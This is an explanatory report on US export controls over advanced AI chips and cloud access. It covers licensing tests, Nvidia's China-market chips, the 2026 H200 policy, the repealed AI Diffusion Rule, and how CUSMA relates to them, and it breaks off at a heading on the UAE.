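# Export controls on AI chips and cloud access, and how CUSMA and other allied trade agreements bear on them

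## How a US export rule reaches a chip in another country

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country and who may receive them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Since October 2022, BIS has used the EAR to restrict sales of the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence, chiefly to keep them from China. The controls can also apply to sales between other countries. A company in Taiwan that sells a server to a company in Malaysia can need permission from BIS, even though neither company is American and the server never enters the United States.

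Trade agreements are a separate body of law from export controls. The Canada–United States–Mexico Agreement (CUSMA), called USMCA in the United States and T-MEC in Mexico, has governed trade among its three members since 1 July 2020. It covers matters such as tariffs, rules on where goods originate, and digital trade. Its members do not use it to draw up common lists of sensitive goods or to license their sale, so a chip that crosses a North American border duty-free may still need a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

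### Why governments control AI chips

Developers train an advanced AI model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numerical settings using vast amounts of data. This can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks, and answering users' requests afterwards takes many more. Very few companies can make such chips. Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market, designed its H100 with 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon. According to NVIDIA (2022), TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, makes the H100 on a customised process. Chips are an attractive target for a government that wants to slow a rival's progress in AI because they come from a few known factories and must be shipped, whereas code and data are easy to copy.

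BIS (2023) gave its reasons when it revised the original controls: China could use the chips, and models trained on them, to develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the agency added cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. (That rule refers to "Super Intelligence" or "SI" semiconductors. An executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official use, and the goods are the same.)

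Commenting on the first version of the controls, one member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, some of them Chinese, would replace American sellers. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that one country imposes alone, and that it meant to keep them narrow. That concern also helps explain why the rules apply outside the United States. TSMC makes the H100 in Taiwan, so a control that covered only goods leaving American ports would miss most of the trade.

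### From the design office to the data centre

BIS has authority over any item that is "subject to the EAR". BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, applies this term to everything physically in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is now, and certain foreign-made goods with a close enough link to American parts or technology. The seller of such an item has to check what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what, to determine whether the sale needs a licence.

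An H100 begins as design files in the United States, and their location makes them subject to the EAR. When Nvidia sends them to TSMC in Taiwan, it makes an *export*, a shipment or transmission out of the country. BIS's AI chip controls do not require a licence for this export because Taiwan is not among the destinations they cover. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip technology to a foreign colleague, BIS also treats this as an export, to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

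TSMC then makes the chip, which has never been in the United States. BIS claims authority over it through the *foreign direct product rule*. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2011) makes a foreign-made item subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified technology or software, such as certain chip designs and design programs. The item is also subject to the EAR if it is made by a plant, or by a major piece of equipment in a plant, that is itself the direct product of such technology or software. Advanced chip factories depend on American machines and design software, so a chip like the H100 very likely meets at least one of these conditions.

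The rule exists in several versions, each with its own list of products and, usually, destinations. According to BIS, the version for certain spacecraft items applies only when the goods are bound for countries under arms embargoes or similar restrictions, but the version for advanced computing covers every destination. BIS kept that worldwide reach in November 2026 while formally rescinding most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan for worldwide licensing that it had never enforced. The law firm Morrison Foerster called the combination a major development in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

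Suppose TSMC's customer now sends the chip to a server maker elsewhere in Taiwan. This is an *in-country transfer*, because the chip gets a new user without leaving the country. When the server maker ships the finished machine to a data centre in a third country, it makes a *reexport*. BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* covers sending a controlled item between two foreign countries by any means. If the item passes through other countries on the way, BIS looks to its final destination. If the data centre's owner later sells the server to another company in that country, that is another in-country transfer, and the new buyer's identity matters as much as the first buyer's did.

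A second test, the *de minimis* rule, can apply to the server itself, which is a foreign-made product with parts from many places. This rule covers foreign-made items that contain American parts or other content, while the foreign direct product rule covers those made with American know-how and tools. A foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if controlled US-origin content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent if it is going to one of the most heavily restricted countries, such as Iran or Cuba. BIS has the seller calculate the percentage by dividing the value of the controlled US content by the value of the whole item.

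If a $300,000 server contains $60,000 of controlled American parts, their share is 20 per cent. On this test, the server is subject to the EAR if it goes to Iran but not if it goes to Malaysia. The destination also affects which parts count. Under BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, a part generally counts as controlled content only if it would need a licence, or a licence exception, to go to the finished product's destination country. BIS allows no de minimis share for some goods, including certain chipmaking machines that contain an American chip and are bound for China.

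An AI server whose share of controlled US content is below the de minimis limit may still be subject to the EAR as a foreign direct product, because meeting either test is enough. Taiwan and the country where the data centre is located may also have their own export rules, and Part 734 does not relieve the seller of obligations under them.

Once the server is running, people in other countries can use its computing power without the chip being moved. BIS concluded in 2009 that renting out computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, but it narrowed that position in November 2026, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

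### Classifying and measuring the chip

Once the seller knows that the server is subject to the EAR, it has to find the server's classification on BIS's Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number. The number's first digit gives the broad category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and its letter gives the type of item (A for physical goods). Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Some products that meet the AI chip criteria belong mainly to another entry, for example because they also perform encryption, and BIS marks these with a ".z" paragraph. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classified as EAR99 and rarely need a licence.

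Whether a chip belongs in 3A090 depends largely on its *total processing performance*, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers processed

The score includes bit length because chips handle short numbers faster than long ones. A chip that does twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers gets the same score at both lengths, so the seller gains nothing by quoting the slower figure. If the scores differ, the highest one counts.

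NVIDIA's product page lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the SXM version of the H100, which is used in large AI servers. That number assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros that occur in a set pattern. BIS's calculation uses the "dense" speed, without the shortcut, which a footnote in the datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) gives as half the figure shown. Half of 3,958 is 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The 16-bit speed gives the same result (989.5 × 16 = 15,832). Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, lists the dense 8-bit speed as 1,978.9, which matches NVIDIA's number after rounding.

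So the H100 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 that puts a data-centre chip in the strictest category, 3A090.a, on speed alone. Using Nvidia's headline number without halving it would give 31,664. The H100 NVL, a slower version on the same product page, scores about 13,400 by the same method.

The formula is simpler than the one it replaced. A commenter on the 2022 rule had complained that only a small group of experts could follow it, and that other firms would "over-comply" by giving up lawful sales. BIS disagreed that so few people could follow the rule, but it still simplified the calculation.

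A factory does not always know what a customer's design is for, so BIS presumes that certain advanced logic chips belong in 3A090.a and are meant for data centres unless the manufacturer or packaging firm shows otherwise. In an April 2026 rule, BIS (2026) described three ways to rebut the presumption, which depend on whether BIS has approved or authorised the designer or the packaging company. In November, the agency narrowed those options for some designers, depending on where they are located or where their parent company is headquartered. The presumption makes no difference for an H100, because its speed puts it in 3A090.a regardless.

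### When the seller needs a licence

BIS sorts countries into groups. Group A includes members of export control arrangements and other partners, and Group D lists countries that raise particular concerns: D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Membership can change, as when BIS (2026) removed Cambodia from D:5 after the State Department had dropped it from the corresponding list in November 2025. BIS requires licences to send AI chips to destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5. When it set this scope in 2023, it excluded countries that also belonged to two of the partner groups. In November 2026 it extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of *diversion*, the movement of chips to users or countries not permitted to have them.

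The buyer's ownership can matter more than the address. Since November 2023 BIS has required a licence when the recipient, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, even if the chips go somewhere else. Confusion followed in May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved this requirement to another part of the regulations. As the law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the agency then issued guidance confirming that the requirement stood. For a server full of H100s leaving Taiwan, the results at the end of November 2026 looked like this:

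| Destination and buyer | Licence for the shipment? |
|---|---|
| Canada, Canadian-owned firm | No, unless a control on the use or user applies |
| Canada, subsidiary of a Chinese firm | Yes, because of the parent's headquarters |
| Malaysia, Malaysian-owned firm | Yes, because of the destination |
| Malaysia, subsidiary of a US firm | No, if the seller meets reporting conditions and no other control applies |
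| China, Chinese firm | Yes |

Canada's place in the first row comes from BIS's own country groups. CUSMA has no part in it.

Controls on who uses a chip and for what often depend on the seller's "knowledge", which the EAR define broadly to include awareness of a high probability that something is true. BIS can infer that awareness if a seller deliberately avoids the facts. For example, an order for several hundred AI servers from a trading company with no data centre should prompt questions, and a seller who chooses not to ask them takes a legal risk. BIS publishes lists of such "red flags" and added five in 2023.

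A *licence exception* is a standing permission, with conditions, for some sales that would otherwise need a licence. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) described two for advanced computing items, only one of which required the seller to notify BIS beforehand. Both were for less powerful chips or chips not meant for data centres, so an H100 did not qualify. Separate restrictions excluded embargoed and sanctioned countries such as Iran and Russia.

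Everyone else has to apply for a license, and their chances depend on the review policy. Under a *presumption of denial*, officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve. Under *case-by-case review*, they have no default answer and weigh the particular buyer, use and safeguards. BIS also adopted a presumption of approval in 2023 for most sales outside Macau and the D:5 countries. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved sales to China and Macau of Nvidia's H200, equivalent chips and less advanced ones such as the H100 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on certain conditions. Sellers of these chips still have to apply, and BIS can still refuse.

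## Selling AI chips to China: performance limits and licences

BIS has changed the limits on AI chip sales to China several times since October 2022, and Nvidia twice designed chips that fell just below them. In 2025 the Trump administration began to allow sales of more powerful chips in return for a share of the revenue. By the end of May 2026 BIS had licensed hundreds of thousands of these chips, but few have reached data centres in mainland China, largely because the Chinese government has restricted them.

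### How Nvidia stayed under the limits

Under the October 2022 test, a chip needed a licence only if it met both of two thresholds. It had to score at least 4,800 for speed, calculated by the same multiplication that BIS later named TPP, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions. The data rate matters because chips that train a large model together repeatedly share their results, so slow links leave fast chips idle.

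Nvidia's A100, then in wide use, scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded to the rule with the A800, the same chip with its links cut to 400. It then cut the H100's links to make the H800, which kept the H100's processing speed and could be sold to China without a licence. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

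In October 2023 BIS stopped testing link speed, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself. That left another way round. A designer could replace one large chip with several small ones, each scoring less than 4,800, and fit more of them into the server. BIS dealt with this by adding a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's silicon, in square millimetres

Only silicon made with the more advanced types of transistor counts towards the area, so a designer can't lower the density by adding older, cheaper circuits to the chip. A data-centre chip falls into the strictest category, 3A090.a, if it has a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A milder category, 3A090.b, covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

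The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and 814 square millimetres of silicon, which gives it a density of 19.4, so it exceeds the limits on both measures. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule, using the same silicon with much of its computing capacity switched off. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. It is below the first limit for the milder category by 32 points of TPP and below the second by 0.3 of density.

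| Chip | TPP | Links (GB per second) | Density | Caught by 2022 test? | Caught by 2023 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's speed by BIS's measure, but that figure understates its usefulness. Nvidia gave it the H100's full 900-gigabyte-per-second links to other chips, whose speed BIS no longer measured, and faster memory than the H100 (4,000 gigabytes per second against 3,350). Memory speed matters a great deal for *inference*, running a finished model to answer users, because the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's settings from memory as it produces text.

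### The H20 and H200 decisions

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory or link speed, to China. BIS did this without changing its published thresholds, because it can impose a licence requirement by informing a company directly. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in H20 inventory and purchase commitments. In July the company said officials had promised to grant the licences.

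In August the administration announced that Nvidia and AMD, a rival American chip designer, could sell certain AI chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15 per cent of the proceeds. Later that month Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that the government had not "published a regulation codifying such requirement", as Fortune (2025) reported. The legal basis was also doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

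Large orders from China then failed to arrive. Nvidia had said that it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the following quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved, but China's internet regulator had summoned the company at the end of July over alleged security risks in the chip. A summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call by VectorShift, a software company, puts H20 sales for the quarter at about $50 million and attributes the low figure to geopolitics and stronger Chinese competitors. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $57 billion, according to its *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

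On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the H200. This chip has larger and faster memory than the H100 but the same processor, so its TPP is also about 15,800. That is nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, which the government had restricted eight months earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) gave the purpose as strengthening national security.

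The government raised its share to 25 per cent and began collecting it through an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) described how the tariff is charged when the chips enter the United States on their way to China. Because the tariff is on imports, it is not formally an export tax.

### The conditions in the January 2026 rule

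BIS put the decision into its regulations on 15 January 2026. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory speed, the H20's main strength, had not previously been part of the test. The H200's memory runs at 4,800 gigabytes per second. BIS also named AMD's MI325X as an example, and that chip is just under both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000. Nvidia's newer B200, from its Blackwell generation, far exceeds both.

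BIS reviews licence applications case by case only for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Sending an H200 straight from Taiwan to Shanghai would be a reexport, and BIS would still presume denial. It would also presume denial if the buyer were a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country. The Chinese internet company Alibaba therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

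Next comes a cap on volume. At the time of the application, the seller must show that:

TPP sent to China and Macau ≤ 50% of TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States

Both totals cover the same model of chip, so in practice the cap limits the number of chips. If American customers had received a million H200s since the model's launch, up to 500,000 could go to China. The H200 allowance grows only when American customers buy more H200s, so those who have switched to Blackwell chips no longer add to it. The cap also excludes chips like the H20 from this policy, because they have no American sales. BIS reinforced that exclusion by limiting the policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States when it published the rule.

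The seller also has to certify that sales to China will not delay any American order, and that making the chips will not divert factory capacity from American customers. The second promise is hard to check because the H200 and Nvidia's Blackwell chips are made with closely related TSMC processes, and an outsider can't easily tell what a factory would have made otherwise.

Before each shipment, an independent laboratory must test a sample of the chips in the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered there, be free of Chinese control and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. Under the rule, it has to confirm only that the chip's speed, links and memory do not exceed the figures in the application. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that BIS described the tests more broadly to the press, saying they would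 verify "performance and security". BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the laboratory's clients then lose case-by-case review until they find another.

Several conditions concern the customer. The seller must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses, and must describe the buyer's physical security and its "Know Your Customer" procedures for screening its own clients. The screening matters because the buyer may be a cloud company that rents the chips out. The seller must also give BIS a list of intended remote users who are located in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran, or whose parent companies are based there. Read literally, this rule would require Alibaba's cloud business to name every Chinese company it expected to rent the chips.

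A cloud company must also promise not to pass on *model weights*, the numerical settings of a trained model, to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. It also may not give barred users remote access to algorithms trained on the chips. Rentals of computing power were still outside the EAR at the time, but BIS controlled them here through conditions on the hardware's sale. BIS has no inspectors in Chinese data centres to check who logs in, so it relies heavily on the buyer's own records. It expected the new policy to bring only about 100 more licence applications a year.

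Many in Congress disliked the change. At a House hearing the day before the rule took effect, lawmakers and expert witnesses doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI but warned against giving it wider access to advanced chips. A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill to require licences for certain chips. Roll Call (2026) reported that the White House opposed the bill.

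### What BIS licensed and what arrived

In November 2026 the same committee published licensing records that BIS normally keeps confidential. They show that between December 2025 and May 2026 companies asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS approved 879,000, about one in four. According to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as companies with Chinese military backing. That list is separate from BIS's restrictions and does not by itself rule out a licence, but the approvals are hard to reconcile with the promise that no chip will go to a military user.

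Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pushed staff to speed up H200 licences, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

An approval only permits a shipment, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) pointed out that the committee's records carry the note "Approved, not shipped". In May, about ten Chinese firms were cleared to buy the H200, but none had received any. Kessler told Congress in July that shipments had begun but were "very few", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. By August, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

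By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government's limits on imports. In July, Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. The officials wanted them to favour Chinese chips for inference. In early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports into the mainland, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

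Hong Kong may have been chosen because it satisfies both governments' rules. James (2026) wrote in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. BIS would normally refuse a licence for a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia or Singapore, but it treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a licence for China covers delivery there.

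On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. She added that "we are no longer shipping" them and gave no reason. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $115.8 billion, so these sales made up about 2 per cent of it.

These figures are difficult to reconcile. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 Hong Kong chips in that quarter for $2.4 billion, each would have sold for $4,000, about a third of the list price of a much weaker Nvidia card that Chinese firms were ordering at the time. At a more plausible $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips. Nvidia may have recorded many of the Hong Kong chips as sales in other quarters, or not yet recorded them at all, or the two sources may have overestimated the stockpile. The number that has reached the mainland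 is clearer, though still approximate. Several large internet companies have about 10,000 H200s each, and small quantities have come in through intermediaries.

### Do the limits slow Chinese AI?

Supporters of strict limits want to deprive Chinese AI developers of computing power for as long as possible. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued instead that American companies should compete for Chinese customers. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) quotes him as saying that "to concede that market" would be "a disservice to our country". On this view, every sale that BIS blocks goes to Huawei, the Chinese maker of Ascend AI chips, and pays for its next design.

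China is short of computing power. At the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier, according to a person cited by AsiaOne. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Buyers would have little reason to pay such prices if Chinese chips could do the same work. AsiaOne also reported that the H200 is particularly useful for training and has capabilities no Chinese chip yet matches.

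It is less clear how much of the shortage comes from the limits on chip sales. Separate controls on chipmaking equipment also restrict how many chips Huawei can make. Since mid-2026 Beijing has been adding to the shortage too. If it released the Hong Kong stockpile, mainland companies would have 600,000 more chips, which the United States has already agreed to sell them. The high prices of October 2026 are therefore partly the result of Chinese import policy.

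Huang's side can point to the progress of Chinese chips. DeepSeek, which trained V3 on Nvidia's H800s, has since adapted models to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. James wrote in August 2026 that Chinese-made chips dominated the Chinese market and that the H200 had come too late for Nvidia. But running a finished model is less demanding for a chip than training one. Beijing's July instructions to companies reflected this difference and assigned American chips to training and Chinese chips to running finished models.

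The H200 episode also weakens the claim that more American sales would hold back Chinese chipmaking. After BIS made sales possible, Chinese companies applied for millions of chips, but their own government blocked most of the imports. China had set targets for domestic chip production in 2015, and Huawei released its first Ascend training chip in 2019, before any of these limits existed. Huang's supporters could reply that the controls of 2022 and the reversals of 2025 taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers, and that one policy change in Washington would not undo that lesson. The evidence from 2026 fits either account, because nobody can observe how hard Beijing would have pushed Chinese chips if the United States had never restricted exports of its own.

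Meanwhile, Chinese companies are buying large numbers of weaker chips. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card that meets the export limits, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If the card's TPP is just under 4,800, then 3 million of them would have the raw speed of about 900,000 H200s, slightly more than all the chips BIS approved in those six months. That is an upper bound. Companies would also find it much harder to combine so many small cards to train one large model, but the cards could be very useful for inference. BIS does not cap how many compliant cards a company may buy.

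## The AI Diffusion Rule and the country-by-country deals that followed

The limits on sales to China did not apply to most of the world. A company in Poland, Brazil or Mexico could buy as many H100s as Nvidia would sell it, and BIS worried that some of those chips, or the models trained on them, would end up in Chinese hands. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the agency issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set limits for nearly every country. BIS never enforced the rule, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May. The administration has since dealt with governments one at a time. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has received especially favourable terms. Since July 2026, its government and two of its companies have been able to buy AI chips without a licence or a numerical limit.

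### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send chips in the strictest category, 3A090.a, to any country, but relaxed that requirement more for some places than for others.

The most favoured group had 18 members besides the United States. They were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and twelve European countries: the United Kingdom, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Germany, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain and Italy. A company in one of these places could buy any number of chips without a licence, as long as its ultimate parent was also based in the group. In return it had to certify that it would not pass the chips to companies outside the group, or rent those companies enough computing power to train the most advanced models.

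BIS kept its existing strict rules for China, the other Group D:5 countries and Macau. The remaining countries fell in between. Their companies needed a licence for large purchases, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of approval until the country reached a national limit on computing power, then refuse them.

The rule also extended export controls to model weights for the first time. A developer would have needed a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS exempted models whose weights anyone can download, and it let developers send controlled weights to the favoured countries without a licence.

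### The limits in H100s

BIS wrote its limits in TPP, which means little to anyone planning a data centre. Dividing by the H100's score of 15,832 turns them into numbers of chips:

| Limit | TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National limit, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National limit with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
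| Approved operator in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Approved operator in one country, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| Approved operator in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

BIS probably set its limits for approved operators by choosing round numbers of H100s and converting them to TPP, since every limit is an exact multiple of 10,000 chips at 15,825 TPP each.

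The exception for small orders would have let a university or a mid-sized company buy up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The seller would have had to ship directly to the buyer, without a distributor, and notify BIS of any shipment above about 200 H100s. The buyer would have had to certify that its total purchases from all sellers stayed under the limit.

Larger orders counted towards the national limit of about 50,000 H100s, which covered 2025 through 2027. A government could as much as double its limit by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. Because the limit was measured in TPP, a newer chip with twice the H100's score would have counted as two H100s.

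Data-centre companies could go well beyond the national limit if they became "validated end users". To do so, they had to accept detailed security requirements and go through what BIS called an "intensive application process", which included review by other departments. BIS offered two versions, one of which, the *national* approval, was open to companies from almost anywhere outside Macau and Group D:5. BIS set the limits for this approval, shown in the last three rows of the table, about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Chips that a company bought this way did not count towards the national limit, and several companies in one country could each have their own approval.

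A *universal* approval let a company from the favoured group build in many countries under a single authorisation. The company could place no more than 25 per cent of its total AI computing power outside the favoured group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States. An American cloud company with a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 at home. It could have put the other 500,000 in Canada, but no more than 70,000 in Mexico.

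### Canada on the list, Mexico off it

BIS treated Canada and Mexico differently because its list of favoured destinations includes Canada but not Mexico, although both belong to CUSMA. A Canadian-owned company in Toronto could have bought 20,000 H100s after signing a certificate. A Mexican-owned company in Monterrey would have needed a licence for the same order, which would have used up two-fifths of Mexico's three-year limit. This would have been a new restriction, since BIS did not otherwise require licences to send AI chips to ordinary Mexican buyers.

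BIS gave two criteria for the list. A government had to have measures in place to stop the diversion of advanced technology, and the country needed an "ecosystem" in which companies would use advanced AI to further security interests shared with the United States. Neither criterion mentions trade agreements, and the choice of countries suggests that they carried little weight. Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom were on the list without a comprehensive free trade agreement with the United States, while Singapore and Israel, which have had one for more than twenty years, were left off. Mexico was also left off despite being a CUSMA member, and CUSMA membership is unlikely to be why Canada was included.

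Mexico, like most other countries, would have benefited from a licence exception for manufacturing, which BIS created so that the rule would not disrupt supply chains. Private companies outside Macau and Group D:5 could receive controlled chips without a licence to build products with them, and those chips did not count towards national limits. Under this exception, a factory in Mexico could have kept assembling AI servers for American customers, but it could not have used the chips to train models.

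### The case for the rule and the objections

BIS argued that training an advanced model takes a large cluster of chips in a known place. If such clusters stood only in low-risk countries or in data centres that met American security standards, the models would be harder to steal and the chips harder to divert. BIS also pointed to reports that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries the controls didn't cover. A worldwide licence requirement would let it review such sales in advance and know where the chips were.

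The limits also gave the United States leverage, because companies that wanted more than a few thousand chips had a reason to accept BIS's security standards and governments had a reason to offer assurances. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* described the caps on placement as a way to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. BIS still accepted that American developers might need large clusters overseas, and it argued that useful applications would spread faster if trusted foreign companies had their own chips.

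Chip and AI executives said the rule would hold back development, and European Union officials feared losing access to chips they needed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Europeans had a particular grievance because BIS had put ten of the EU's 27 member states on the favoured list and left out the other 17, including Poland, a NATO ally. Goods normally move freely inside the EU's single market, but a German company would have needed American authorisation to move a rack of H100s from Berlin to Warsaw.

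The national limits were less severe than the figure of 50,000 H100s makes them look, because approved operators could build far beyond them. Much depended on how fast BIS could process the applications, which was never tested. The complaint that the rule was too complex is harder to answer. Before shipping an order, a seller might have to check the buyer's location, the headquarters of the buyer's ultimate parent, what the buyer had bought from everyone else that year and how much of the national limit remained. When the Trump administration dropped the rule, BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic".

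### How the rule ended

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it with a simpler one. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, noted that BIS issued three guidance documents that week, which focused more narrowly on China's access to chips.

The replacement was slow to appear. BIS sent a draft to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Meanwhile, the Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations, but BIS declined to apply most of it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release announcing this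 policy was itself a rule under a law that requires agencies to send new rules to Congress. The non-enforcement policy therefore could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explained.

A more serious problem was uncertainty over the licence requirement that had applied to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies since November 2023. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement into the same paragraph as the new worldwide requirement, so exporters could not be sure whether BIS was still enforcing it. The requirement for weaker chips, those in 3A090.b, had stayed where it was. On the most permissive reading, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence to buy a weaker AI chip but not to buy Nvidia's most powerful one.

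BIS settled the question on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), saying that its decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had never covered these subsidiaries. It added that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide" data-centre operators to stop using or servicing the chips they already had.

That last concession suggests that BIS thought some operators had bought chips believing they needed no licence. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese companies might have acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips this way, but that Trump administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap. The article put the gap at 18 months, though little more than a year passed between the May 2025 announcement and the guidance. Formally, the officials have a fair case,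 since BIS had never said it was dropping the 2023 requirement. But an exporter who read only the announcement and the regulations could reasonably have been unsure whether it still applied, and *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, attributed the guidance to questions from industry.

BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, through a new rule that also limits Chinese companies' ability to rent chips in foreign data centres. The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement, several of the licence exceptions and the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster pointed out that the manufacturing exception remains.

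### The United Arab Emirates

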